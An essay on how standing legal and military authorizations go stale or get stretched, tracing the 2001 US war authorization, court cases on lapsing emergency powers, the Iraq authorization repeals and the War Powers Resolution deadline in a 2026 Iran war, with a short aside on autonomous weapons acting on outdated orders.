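# Standing authorizations that outlive their reasons, from the 2001 war authorization to autonomous forces

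## What a standing authorization is and how it goes stale

A standing authorization is a permission that covers many future acts and lasts until someone withdraws it or it runs out. Governments give them when they expect to need force, or powers that ordinary law withholds, more than once and at times they cannot predict. For example, a legislature may authorize a president to fight an enemy for as long as the fighting takes, or a general may tell a garrison whom it may shoot. The body that gives the permission (the grantor) decides once, after which the person or force that receives it (the holder) can act repeatedly without asking again.

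Grantors write standing authorizations for particular circumstances, such as an invasion or a riot, and those circumstances change. The best-known example is the authorization for the use of military force that the US Congress passed days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidents kept using it long afterwards. In several countries, soldiers or officeholders have also used emergency decrees as cover for a power grab, meaning an illegal seizure or extension of control over the state. Engineers are now working toward autonomous forces that could hold such authorizations themselves. These are armed machines that patrol, select and engage targets under stored instructions, without a human decision for each act. Someone could use an old order stored in these machines for a power grab that soldiers would refuse to carry out.

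### The parts of a permission

Suppose raiders keep crossing a river at night to attack an air base, and a general permits the base guard to fire on any armed group that comes within two kilometres of the fence after dark. The general is the grantor and the guard is the holder. The target is any armed group, the place is the two-kilometre belt around the base, and the purpose is to protect the base. The duration is open because the general set no end date. The remaining part is the factual condition, the situation the grantor meant the permission to address, which here is the raids.

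An order can leave some of these parts unwritten. The factual condition is especially easy to omit because everyone at the base knows about the raids when the order is written and sees no need to mention them. A guard who arrives five years later has only the text, which doesn't explain that the raids were the reason for the order.

### Single-use and standing permissions

A nuclear launch order works differently because it permits only one strike. According to Brookings (2020), a research institute in Washington, an American president who decides to launch proves their identity with unique codes from a card called the "biscuit" and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. The Secretary of Defense or another official then generally verifies where the order came from. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* describes the message sent to the crews, which specifies the targets, the number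 of warheads and the time, and includes codes that the crews compare with codes in their own safes. A second strike would require a second order, and the facts behind the first have little time to change before the crews act on it.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces standing and single-use permissions through declassified American documents. In July 1945, General Carl Spaatz received a standing directive that named four Japanese cities, allowed him to drop the first atomic bomb on one of them after about August 3, and provided for additional bombs "as soon as made ready". The bombing of Nagasaki therefore needed no new order after Hiroshima. On August 10 the head of the bomb project, General Leslie Groves, reported that a third bomb would be ready for use after August 17 or 18. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it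 over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender early that day, so the facts behind the standing permission were changing when Marshall's note replaced it with a single-use one.

Single-use permission suits a weapon that its owner hopes never to fire, but a force on continuous patrol needs lasting permission because it meets its targets without warning and may have only seconds to respond. President Eisenhower made this point to the National Security Council in February 1956, when he asked its members to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack and suggested that the commander would use every weapon at hand. That April he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, and in 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if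 they had no time or means to reach the president. According to Knight-Boyle, the reasoning was that the country had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get a nuclear order from the president to the forces.

Technology gradually closed those gaps, but the permissions lasted longer. President Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, although McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". From 1957, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. They remained in place under three presidents until Johnson revised them in October 1968, after every adviser at the meeting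 urged him to. The last formal advance authority of this sort, which belonged to the commander of North American air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. Much of the record remains classified, and the Soviet threat had not vanished by 1968, so these orders were at most partly out of date.

### Two ways of going wrong

In the air base example, suppose the raiders make peace and disband. The general has retired, the successor has never read the order, and nobody withdraws it. Three winters later, two shepherds with rifles walk along the river after dark, and a guard shoots them. The guard has followed the order exactly, but the order is stale, meaning that it remains in force after its factual condition has ended.

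Suppose the same base is operating during a disputed election, and its commander sides with the loser. Police officers loyal to the winner are driving at night along the main road to the capital, which runs through the two-kilometre belt. The commander argues that the police are an armed group, so the guard may stop them, with gunfire if necessary. The order's wording does cover the police, but the general who signed it was thinking of raiders. This is stretching, which means using an old permission for a target, place or purpose that its grantor did not have in mind.

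Neglect alone is enough to kill the shepherds, and an end date would have prevented their deaths. Stretching an order is deliberate, and an end date gives weaker protection against it because a commander can stretch an order on its first night, while the raids are still going on. Narrower wording about targets and purposes helps then, as does a subordinate or court able to refuse. The two failures also feed each other. While the raids continue, the general has a reason to read the guard's reports and notice an odd use of the order. After the raids stop, the general's attention goes elsewhere, but the order stays available to anyone who remembers it.

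### Can a permission die with its reason?

In American law, a power that rests on an emergency can lapse when the emergency ends, even if no one repeals it. The classic statement is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). Wartime government hiring had crowded Washington, and in 1919 Congress passed a two-year law that let a Rent Commission set rents there. In August 1921 Congress extended the law to May 22, 1922, and on that day it declared that the emergency still existed and extended the law again, to May 1924. In August 1922 the commission cut rents at the Chastleton, an apartment building. Its owners sued, arguing that the emergency of 1919 was over and that without it the Constitution's protection of property forbade the order.

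Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, granted that judges owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts. But he wrote that a court may not ignore an obvious mistake when a law's validity depends on the declaration being true. To the extent that Congress's declaration concerned the future, it was "no more than prophecy". He concluded that a law that rests on an emergency "may cease to operate" if the emergency ends or the facts change, even if the law was valid when passed.

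Holmes then looked at Washington. The government had cut back its hiring, builders had apparently been busy, and a high cost of living could not by itself justify rent control. If the only question had been whether the law was in force in April 1924, the justices would have felt compelled to answer no. But the rent order dated from 1922, so the Court needed to know the state of the city at earlier dates. It reversed the judgment and sent the facts to a trial court. The famous sentence therefore comes from a case in which the justices did not formally strike down the law. Lower courts have continued to cite it in domestic disputes, including a challenge to rent control in Berkeley, California.

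The idea has had far less force against the executive in war. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) the same Court considered the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation whenever there is a "declared war". Ludecke was a German and former Nazi who had escaped from one of Hitler's concentration camps and published a book about it in the United States. In July 1945, after Germany's surrender, the president ordered the removal of enemy aliens whom the attorney general considered dangerous, including Ludecke. His case also affected another 530 people under removal orders. Ludecke argued that the power had ended with the fighting.

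The Court ruled against Ludecke. Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion first gave the practical reason that a government can hardly deport people to an enemy country during the fighting, so a power that ended with the fighting would be useless. His larger reason was that ending a war, whether by treaty, legislation or presidential proclamation, "is a political act". The president had proclaimed that a state of war still existed. Frankfurter reasoned that if judges held otherwise because the Nazi state had collapsed and left nobody to sign a peace, they would be taking over the work of the political branches.

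This argument has some merit. In 1948 the United States still had armies abroad and no peace terms, and a judge is badly placed to say how dangerous a defeated country remains. But the president, who held the power, was also among those entitled to say whether the war that justified it was over. A holder in that position has little reason to find that its own authorization has gone stale.

The two cases differ partly because Congress drafted the laws differently. The rent law faced a constitutional objection that only an actual housing shortage could answer, so the judges had to examine the shortage. The Alien Enemy Act depends on declared war, a legal status that politicians can maintain on paper. According to a footnote in *Ludecke*, Congress may end a power on "a day certain or a defined event", but if it ties the power to the existence of a war, it leaves the political branches to decide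 when the war is over. Frankfurter left open whether a court could ever find that a war "merely formally kept alive" had in fact ended, because he thought the question too grave to take up before a case compelled it.

### Soldiers, machines and old orders

The person carrying out an old order can doubt it long before a judge hears of it. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), tells subordinates to follow orders until they realize that these are "no longer suitable for the situation". They then have a duty to act on their own judgment, within the limits of what the commander wanted to achieve, and to report. The guard at the river may not do this, but can at least ask whether the order still applies. A machine checks only the conditions that someone wrote into it. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*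 (2026) that once a person activates an autonomous weapon, sensor readings and a general "target profile" trigger each strike, and the user does not choose who is hit or exactly when. When activating the weapon, users therefore have to allow for every relevant change they can reasonably foresee. Human operators still supervise almost all such weapons in real time, so the difficulty grows as that supervision decreases. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in August 2026, proposes binding a weapon's permission to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission does not return by itself after the facts have changed. Oktenli has in mind jammed sensors and lost position signals, which a machine can measure, but no sensor measures whether a peace has held or whether an emergency is genuine. A person has to tell the machine that the reason for its order has gone,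 which leaves open who that will be and what the machine will do if nobody does.

### Five rules for ending a permission

An expiry rule, or sunset clause, ends a permission at a set time unless someone acts to keep it. A decision to keep it is a renewal, and whoever can make that decision is the renewer. Drafters also have to settle the lapse state, which is what the holder must do, or what a machine does, once the permission has run out. At the air base, the guard might go back to firing only in self-defence. According to the Modern War Institute article, an existing Pentagon directive provides that an autonomous weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and place should break it off or get further input from its operator.

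If a permission has no ending rule, like the one the general gave, it continues until somebody withdraws it. Under automatic lapse, it ends on a set date or event unless somebody extends it. This is how Congress first wrote the rent law and how a timer inside a weapon works.

Renewal changes who has to act, and its effect depends heavily on who does the renewing. When the holder of a power renews it, as US presidents do with the national emergencies they have declared, the holder also decides whether the power is still needed. Renewal by a legislature brings in a second body. Congress renewed the rent law in 1921 and 1922, and by Holmes's account the second declaration of emergency may soon have stopped matching conditions in the city.

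The fifth rule is review by a court, which can compare the permission with the facts. Review is slow and happens only when someone with a grievance sues. The owners of the Chastleton sued in October 1922. Eighteen months later, the U.S. Supreme Court sent them back to a lower court to prove what conditions in Washington had been two years before.

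## The 2001 US authorization for use of military force

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (AUMF), which gave President George W. Bush war powers with no end date. The whole permission is in one 60-word sentence. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. Its stated purpose is to prevent those same parties from committing future acts of international terrorism against the United States.

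Congress granted this authorization to the president. It describes the target by what it did, without naming anyone, and the president decides who fits the description. It mentions no place and no end date. The nearest thing to a factual condition is that someone attacked New York in 2001, which will remain true whatever happens later. The authorization needs no renewal, whereas the national emergency Bush declared on the day it passed falls under a different law that requires the president to renew the emergency each year.

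The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars*, a statement from two House members who want to repeal the law, describes it as the only American war authorization without a named enemy, geographic scope, duration or list of permitted operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), a legislative history, describes the novelty more narrowly. Congress had earlier permitted force against unnamed nations, but only in specific regions, and it had never before permitted force against "organizations or persons". Unlike a nation, which has borders and a government that can surrender, an organization can move, split or take a new name.

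### What Congress refused

The White House asked for broader authority than Congress granted. Its draft of September 12 covered the people behind the attacks and also gave the president power to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. The Congressional Research Service interpreted this wording as allowing the president to attack any nation, group or individual in the world, at his sole discretion and with no time limit. Key legislators objected, and the final text left the wording out.

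This refusal is the best evidence of what Congress intended. The leaders of both chambers negotiated directly with the White House and skipped the committees, so no committee report explains the wording. The Senate passed the resolution 98–0 on the morning of September 14 and agreed to hold no more votes until after the following Wednesday, so any change by the House would have delayed the law for days. The House passed it unchanged that night, 420–1, with Barbara Lee of California casting the only vote against. Earlier that evening the House had rejected a motion by John Tierney of Massachusetts to require the president to report every 60 days on the use of the power. The reports would have given Congress a regular occasion to reconsider the authorization, though they would not have ended it.

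Tom Daschle, who led the Senate's Democrats, described another refusal in a December 2005 newspaper article. He wrote that minutes before the vote the administration tried to insert "in the United States" after "appropriate force", and that he turned the request down. The change would have allowed the president to use the power at home, potentially against citizens. The official record of the debate doesn't mention the episode, so it rests on his word.

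The White House did gain one sentence in the enacted preamble that was not in the first draft, recognizing that the president has constitutional authority "to deter and prevent acts of international terrorism". A preamble has little legal force, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1889 that it cannot confer powers. But when Bush signed the law, he cited the idea as proof that Congress had recognized a power the president already had.

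### From al-Qaeda to "associated forces"

The early targets fitted the law easily, because al-Qaeda had carried out the attacks and the Taliban government of Afghanistan had sheltered it. American forces began fighting both in October 2001. *Presidential References to the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Weed, 2018), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, collects the letters in which presidents reported such actions to Congress. By September 2002 Bush's letters also covered military training in the Philippines, Georgia and Yemen and detention at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. By 2003 they included a deployment to Djibouti and the interception of ships. Bush described these actions as "consistent with" the 2001 law and claimed to be acting on his own constitutional authority as president. From March 2004 he reported them together under the heading "The Global War on Terrorism",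 although Congress had declined to authorize a war on terrorism in general.

The government also applied the law inside the United States, despite the words that Daschle says he kept out. The president's lawyers cited it to justify electronic surveillance without the usual warrants from a special court. The military detained José Padilla, an American citizen seized on American soil, and a federal appeals court upheld his detention in 2005.

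The phrase "associated forces", which extended the law's reach the most, does not appear in it. In a court brief of March 13, 2009, early in Barack Obama's presidency, government lawyers defined whom the United States could hold at Guantánamo. According to Bradley and Goldsmith (2017), in *Obama's AUMF Legacy*, the brief claimed authority to detain anyone who was part of, or substantially supported, the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces. The lawyers borrowed the idea from the law of war, in which a state that joins one side of a war becomes a co-belligerent and so a lawful target for the other side. They reasoned that the same applies to an armed group that joins al-Qaeda's fight against the United States.

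The argument has some force, because a president who may fight an enemy would be badly hampered if he could not fight the enemy's allies in the same battle. Federal courts accepted the definition in detention cases. The House Armed Services Committee expressly endorsed the 2009 brief, and Congress then adopted the definition in the defence act for fiscal year 2012. Congress, which had granted the original authority, thus approved this step, at least for detention. But co-belligerency is a concept for states. Armed groups often lend each other money, names or fighters without joining a common war, and outsiders have trouble telling which groups have joined.

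Executive officials did limit what counted as an associated force. In their account, which Weed summarizes, a group had to be cooperating in some way with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and shared goals or ideology were not enough. Bradley and Goldsmith report, from the journalist Charlie Savage's research, that the Pentagon's general counsel once blocked a strike on al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group, because the group fell outside the definition. The general counsel later changed position because of new intelligence. People outside the government could not easily check such decisions. The Federation of American Scientists noted that in 2013 a Pentagon spokesperson defended keeping the list of associated forces secret, saying that publishing it would lend the groups credibility.

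Under this reading, presidents used the law against organizations that had not existed in 2001. In letters to Congress, Obama reported airstrikes on al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula in Yemen, on al-Shabaab, and on al-Qaeda's North African branch in Libya. These groups had some connection with al-Qaeda. The next target, the Islamic State, was at war with the United States but had broken with al-Qaeda.

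### The Islamic State

In May 2014, officials still described the law as primarily an authorization for the conflict with al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan. That summer the Obama administration began bombing the Islamic State, or ISIS, which had seized territory in Iraq and Syria, and cited the 2001 law as legal authority.

The administration published its full case in December 2016. In Weed's summary, the argument starts in 2004, when the United States determined that al-Qaeda in Iraq was either part of al-Qaeda or an associated force. American forces fought the group under the 2001 law from then on. It later renamed itself the Islamic State (ISIS) and announced a split from al-Qaeda, but it never stopped fighting the United States. The administration maintained that an enemy cannot remove itself from an authorization by breaking with its former partners. It added that Congress had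 supported the campaign by specifically funding it and by authorizing help for local groups fighting ISIS.

If a declared break ended the president's authority, any faction could escape the law just by declaring one, which is a serious concern. But the opposing argument is also strong. ISIS was connected to September 11 only through its association with al-Qaeda, and that association had ended. The executive's own test for an associated force required cooperation with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, which ISIS no longer offered. If association can create the authority, it is hard to see why the authority should be unaffected when the association ends. The administration was now in effect relying on the group's origins rather than its current alliances.

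The argument from funding is weaker. Bradley and Goldsmith point out that the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that governs unapproved wars, forbids inferring authority for hostilities from a spending law unless that law specifically grants it and states that it does. Members of Congress who vote to pay for troops already in combat may also disagree with the decision to send them. In February 2015, Obama sent Congress a draft authorization against ISIS, while maintaining that he did not need one, but Congress did not pass it. When a plaintiff challenged the campaign in *Smith v. Obama*, the administration asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it considered the question a political one that judges should not answer.

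### Nigeria, December 2025

On December 25, 2025, the United States fired Tomahawk missiles at two camps in Sokoto State, in north-western Nigeria. President Donald Trump said he had ordered the strikes "as Commander in Chief" because Islamic State fighters were killing Christians there (*US strikes Islamic State in Nigeria*, FDD's Long War Journal, 2025). *Why Did the United States Conduct Strikes in Nigeria?*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, identifies the probable target as either the Islamic State's Sahel branch or Lakurawa, a local group with growing ties to the Islamic State.

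By then, the link with September 11 had become very indirect. Al-Qaeda planned the attacks, al-Qaeda in Iraq was associated with al-Qaeda, the Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and a West African group belonged to the Islamic State or was drawing closer to it. The purpose had also changed. The 2001 law covers force to prevent terrorism against the United States, whereas Trump spoke of Christians in Nigeria.

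Each year the president must tell Congress about any changes in the legal basis for using force. In the 2025 edition of the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, issued in February 2026, the entries for the scope of the 2001 law and the groups it covers both read only "No change." If bombing a new country did not count as a change, the executive evidently does not treat geography as a limit on the law, and it must already have counted whoever was in the camps as part of the Islamic State.

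The report also gives two different legal bases for the strikes. Its overview lists Nigeria among the places where American forces acted under Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief, and mentions the 2001 law only for detention at Guantánamo. On the next page, it describes the strikes as carried out "Pursuant to the 2001 AUMF". It contradicts itself in the same way on Iraq and Syria. Careless drafting may explain the mismatch, since the overview also miswrites the law's abbreviation as "2021 AUMF". Either way, an administration that believes it has two sources of authority has little reason to work out which one it used, and Congress cannot tell what a repeal would stop.

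According to the later passage, the operation aimed to protect Nigerian civilians, weaken ISIS and "defend American lives at home and abroad", and Nigeria's government consented to it. The last aim would bring the operation within the law's purpose. Nigeria's consent answers a complaint about its sovereignty but has no bearing on what Congress permitted. Justin Amash, a former Republican congressman quoted in Legit.ng's *US Congressman Differ Over Trump's Unilateral Authority to Launch Airstrike in Nigeria*, objected that the 2001 law covers only the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks. Read literally, the law's 60 words support Amash, except that they also cover those who aided or harboured the attackers. But two decades of practice, part of it with Congress's approval, support a much wider reading.

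### How many countries?

Critics often measure how far presidents have stretched the law by the number of countries in which they have used it. Published figures include 14, 19 and 22, and they differ mostly because of their dates. Matthew Weed produced the first count in a memorandum of July 10, 2013, which Barbara Lee had requested and the Congressional Record (2013) reprints. It named ten countries, along with the high seas and detention operations. The Office of Rep. Barbara Lee (2013) put the total at 30 instances and noted that Weed had used only two public sources, the *Federal Register* and the *Compilation of Presidential Documents*.

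In September 2016 the Office of Rep. Barbara Lee (2016) cited a new total from a Congressional Research Service report of 37 military actions in 14 countries under the authorization. A later amendment by Lee, the House Rules Committee's *Sense of Congress regarding the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, raised this to 41 uses in 19 countries. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, also gives the figure of 19 countries in its briefing *The 2002 Iraq AUMF*, which links to Weed's memorandum of February 2018. Weed's tables for 2017 include Niger, Cameroon and Lebanon. In *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, published in December 2021, Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War Project counted 22 countries where any of four presidents had cited the law to justify counterterrorism operations. A statement carried by Common Dreams (2019) gives a higher figure, 30 countries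 in 18 years, but doesn't explain how they were counted.

All three main figures count presidents' references to the law, not military operations. Weed warns that presidents "relied primarily" on their constitutional powers throughout and relied directly on the 2001 law in only a few letters. Some entries involve no fighting, such as the training mission in Georgia. The counts can also be too low. Savell told Common Dreams (2021) that presidents had left several cases of combat and airstrikes out of their reports to Congress. Savell's earlier research had found American counterterrorism activity of some kind, including training, in 85 countries between 2018 and 2020. A count of 22 therefore shows how widely presidents have invoked the law but is a poor measure of how much force they used under it.

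### The warning in *Hamdi*

The US Supreme Court considered early on whether the law might stop fitting the circumstances. The United States held Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001, as an "enemy combatant", eventually in a military prison in Virginia. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, read the authorization as permitting his detention, and Justice Clarence Thomas supplied the fifth vote on that point. A different majority held that Hamdi must have a chance to contest the factual basis for his detention before a neutral decision maker. The government later released him after he agreed to renounce his citizenship (Bomboy, 2026, *Looking Back*, National Constitution Center).

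The 2001 law does not mention detention. O'Connor based the power to detain on the laws of war, which let an army hold captured fighters to keep them from returning to the battlefield, but only while active hostilities last. She warned that this understanding "may unravel" if the conflict turned out to be "entirely unlike" the wars from which those rules had developed.

This comes close to Justice Holmes's view in the Washington rent case that a law may cease to operate when the facts it depends on change. But it is narrower, because O'Connor was discussing how long the government could hold prisoners and did not address where a president could bomb. Later courts did not act on her suggestion. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that whether an armed conflict has ended is a question "left exclusively to the political branches". In a November 2012 speech about how the conflict with al-Qaeda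 might end, Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, had cited *Ludecke v. Watkins* to show that the government's power to detain Germans lasted for years after the fighting with Germany stopped. Obama announced the end of the combat mission in Afghanistan in December 2014, and American forces left the country in 2021. In 2025 the government was still holding prisoners at Guantánamo under the 2001 law.

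The *Hamdi* warning has had little practical effect. To use it, a detainee must show that the war has ended or has changed beyond recognition, and the courts let the officials holding him decide whether it has ended.

### Two Iraq laws that named their enemy

Presidents also stretched two authorizations that did name a country, so the lack of names and places in the 2001 law does not fully explain how it was stretched. The 1991 law authorized the Gulf War against Iraq. The October 2002 law authorized force to enforce United Nations resolutions and against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq", by which Congress meant Saddam Hussein's government. American forces overthrew him in 2003, and the United States declared its mission in Iraq over at the end of 2011.

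Weed's memorandum shows that Bush was citing both laws in March 2004 for operations against terrorists inside Iraq. According to FCNL, the Obama administration cited the 2002 law, which was directed against Saddam Hussein, as an "alternative statutory basis" for fighting ISIS in Iraq in 2014, while saying that it would like Congress to repeal the law. In 2018 the Trump administration claimed that the law covered threats "stemming from" Iraq "in Syria or elsewhere". In January 2020 it used that reading to help justify killing Qassem Soleimani, a general from Iran, which had been one of Saddam's enemies.

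Congress responded by passing a resolution that directed Trump to end the use of force against Iran, and he vetoed it. Congress can authorize force by an ordinary majority, but if the president objects, it needs two-thirds of both chambers to withdraw the authorization. The veto shows a weakness in any permission that lasts until its grantor withdraws it, because the holder can have a say in whether it ends.

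Congress took years to repeal the Iraq laws, as Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* recounts. The House voted to repeal the 2002 law in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Senate agreed in 2023, but a new House had taken office by then, and the measure failed again. In September 2025 the House voted 261–167 to repeal both laws, with 49 Republicans joining every Democrat, according to Common Dreams (2025). The Senate added the same language to its version of the annual defence bill without a recorded vote, and Trump signed the final bill on December 18, 2025. Congress had last repealed a war authorization in 1971, when it withdrew the Gulf of Tonkin resolution that Lyndon Johnson had used for the Vietnam War.

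By then the Iraq laws had become easy to give up. No president since 2011 had cited the 2002 law as the sole authority for an operation, and FCNL told members that repeal would leave existing operations unaffected. Just before the final votes, Task & Purpose, a military news site, predicted that repeal would change nothing about presidents' ability to send troops into combat. The repeal did remove an extra legal justification of the kind used for the strike on Soleimani, but the missiles still struck Nigeria a week after Trump signed the repeal.

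### What repeal of the 2001 law would change

Barbara Lee tried for years to repeal the 2001 law. In 2017 the House Appropriations Committee adopted her repeal amendment with votes from both parties, but Republican leaders removed it from the spending bill at night without a vote, according to a statement in Common Dreams (2017). A 2023 bill to end the law died when that Congress closed in January 2025. In 2023, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats also offered a bill by Gregory Meeks that would have replaced the law with a narrower one limited to certain terrorist hotspots.

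The current attempt at repeal is the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025). Jayapal, a Democrat, and Massie, a Republican, introduced it with four other members on December 16, 2025, and the House referred it to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill would repeal the 2001 law 240 days after enactment, giving the executive about eight months to wind down operations or persuade Congress to pass a replacement. On September 10, 2026, Bomboy wrote that the bill had not progressed through the House. If it does not pass before the current two-year Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again, while the 2001 law remains in force.

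Even if the bill passed, presidents would still claim the power to use force under Article II. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Presidential War Powers* (2020) sets out the test that executive lawyers apply. Under this test, a president may act without Congress, at least where Congress has not restricted the action, if he could reasonably find that it "serves important national interests" and if its expected "nature, scope and duration" fall short of a war in the constitutional sense. Executive lawyers have not defined either condition very precisely, and the executive branch judges for itself whether it has met them.

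Recent practice suggests how much this test allows. The White House relied on Article II for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, its attacks on the Houthi movement in Yemen and its bombing of boats that it said belonged to drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Much of its justification for the boat strikes rested on calling the targets terrorists, whereas other operations had rested on the 2001 law. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, described this reasoning to Roll Call as circular: "Why are they terrorists? 'Because we said they're terrorists.'" The war with Iran that began in February 2026 also did not rely on the 2001 law, and Congress never voted to authorize it.

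Repeal would therefore probably not prevent a strike like the one in Nigeria, since the administration had already named Article II as one of its legal bases. Savell similarly concludes that ending the 2001 law would not by itself end the operations associated with it. Defenders of repeal can answer that an Article II claim is harder to sustain for a long campaign, because the executive's own test requires limited scope and duration, and twelve years of fighting ISIS would be hard to fit within those limits. Repeal would also make operations that relied on the 2001 law subject to the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized fighting, though that helps only if presidents obey the limit.

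Repeal would probably matter most for detention. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, explained in March 2010 that "we are resting our detention authority on a domestic statute". The votes in *Hamdi* that upheld military detention depended on the same law. Without it, the government would have to argue that a president may imprison people for years on constitutional authority alone. Prisoners at Guantánamo, unlike the targets of an airstrike, can challenge that argument in court.

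## The 60-day limit on unauthorized US wars and the 2026 Iran war

Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into combat on his own constitutional authority must stop after 60 days unless Congress has voted to let him continue. Congress enacted the resolution in November 1973, after the Vietnam War and over President Nixon's veto. If Congress does nothing, the war is supposed to end, whereas the 2001 authorization stays in force. American forces have fought Iran on and off since February 2026 without a vote to let the war continue.

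### A deadline that needs no vote

The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains how the 60-day limit works. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The report must give the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration. The 60 days run from the date the report is submitted or the date it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president cannot postpone the deadline by not reporting. After 60 days, the president must end the use of those forces unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorized the fighting, has extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. He can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops if he certifies that their safety requires it.

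Only Congress can therefore authorize the fighting to continue, and without its approval US forces must withdraw. A clause in the Resolution states that it gives the president no authority to use force. Even so, the Congressional Research Service notes that some people read the 60 days as permission to fight for any reason.

Much depends on the word "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee that drafted the Resolution wrote in its report that the word covers "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there is a clear and present danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department told Congress it understood the word to mean that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Presidents have preferred the State Department's version ever since. *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, an analysis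 in the online national security law journal Just Security, argues that the committee's version should prevail because it records what the legislators who passed the law meant. But it concedes that Congress would have been on much stronger ground if it had put the definition in the law.

### What *Chadha* took away

Section 5(c) also lets Congress order forces home at any time, even before the deadline, by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers but does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar device in immigration law, which let a single chamber overturn the attorney general's decision to allow a person to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress must pass such a measure through both chambers and present it to the president. Lawyers widely regard Section 5(c) as unconstitutional because it also bypasses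 the president.

Congress then created a substitute, a joint resolution that moves quickly through the Senate. The president can veto a joint resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when both chambers voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, so stopping a war over his objection takes the same two-thirds majorities as withdrawing an authorization. Just Security calls this an inversion of the Constitution, which requires a majority vote to start a war. Since 1983 the 60-day clock has been the only part of the law that could end a war without a vote in Congress or the president's signature.

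### Iran, February to May 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, which put the 60-day deadline at May 1 (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). On April 7 Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. On April 13 the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports.

The day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that in a ceasefire "the 60-day clock pauses or stops". The Senate voted 47–50 that day against a resolution to end the war (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026)). On May 1 Trump wrote to the leaders of both chambers that "there has been no exchange of fire" with Iran since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". He did not ask for authorization or claim the 30-day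 extension.

Trump had used 36 of his 60 days by April 7. Under Hegseth's "pauses," he would have had 24 days left if fighting resumed, whereas under Trump's "terminated," he would get a new 60. The administration chose the interpretation that gave it more time. On the day of the letter, *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (Everett, 2026) reported that the administration planned to reset the clock if the conflict resumed.

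The argument isn't frivolous. The law requires a president to stop using forces in hostilities, and a president who has actually stopped has complied. He would also have less reason to agree to a ceasefire if it didn't affect the deadline. Earlier presidents of both parties had made similar claims. In the letter, Trump also avoided the more radical position he took with reporters the same day, when he said that presidents considered the law "totally unconstitutional" (CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026)). Justice Department lawyers had accepted in 1980 that Congress may set a 60-day limit.

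### The blockade

But the letter left out the blockade. A blockade works by threatening to fire on ships that try to pass. The U.S. Supreme Court held in the *Prize Cases*, which arose from Lincoln's blockade of the South, that proclaiming a blockade is conclusive evidence of a state of war. More than 50,000 American service members were still in the Middle East, and Hegseth had said they could resume strikes "at the push of a button". That comes close to the House committee's description of a confrontation in which no shots are fired.

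On April 19 an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian-flagged ship, the *Toushka*, and Marines then boarded it from helicopters and seized it. The administration could argue that firing at a merchant ship is not an "exchange" of fire, but that argument did not cover May 4, when American forces escorting ships through the Strait of Hormuz shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. He placed these attacks "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations", a threshold that does not appear in the Resolution.

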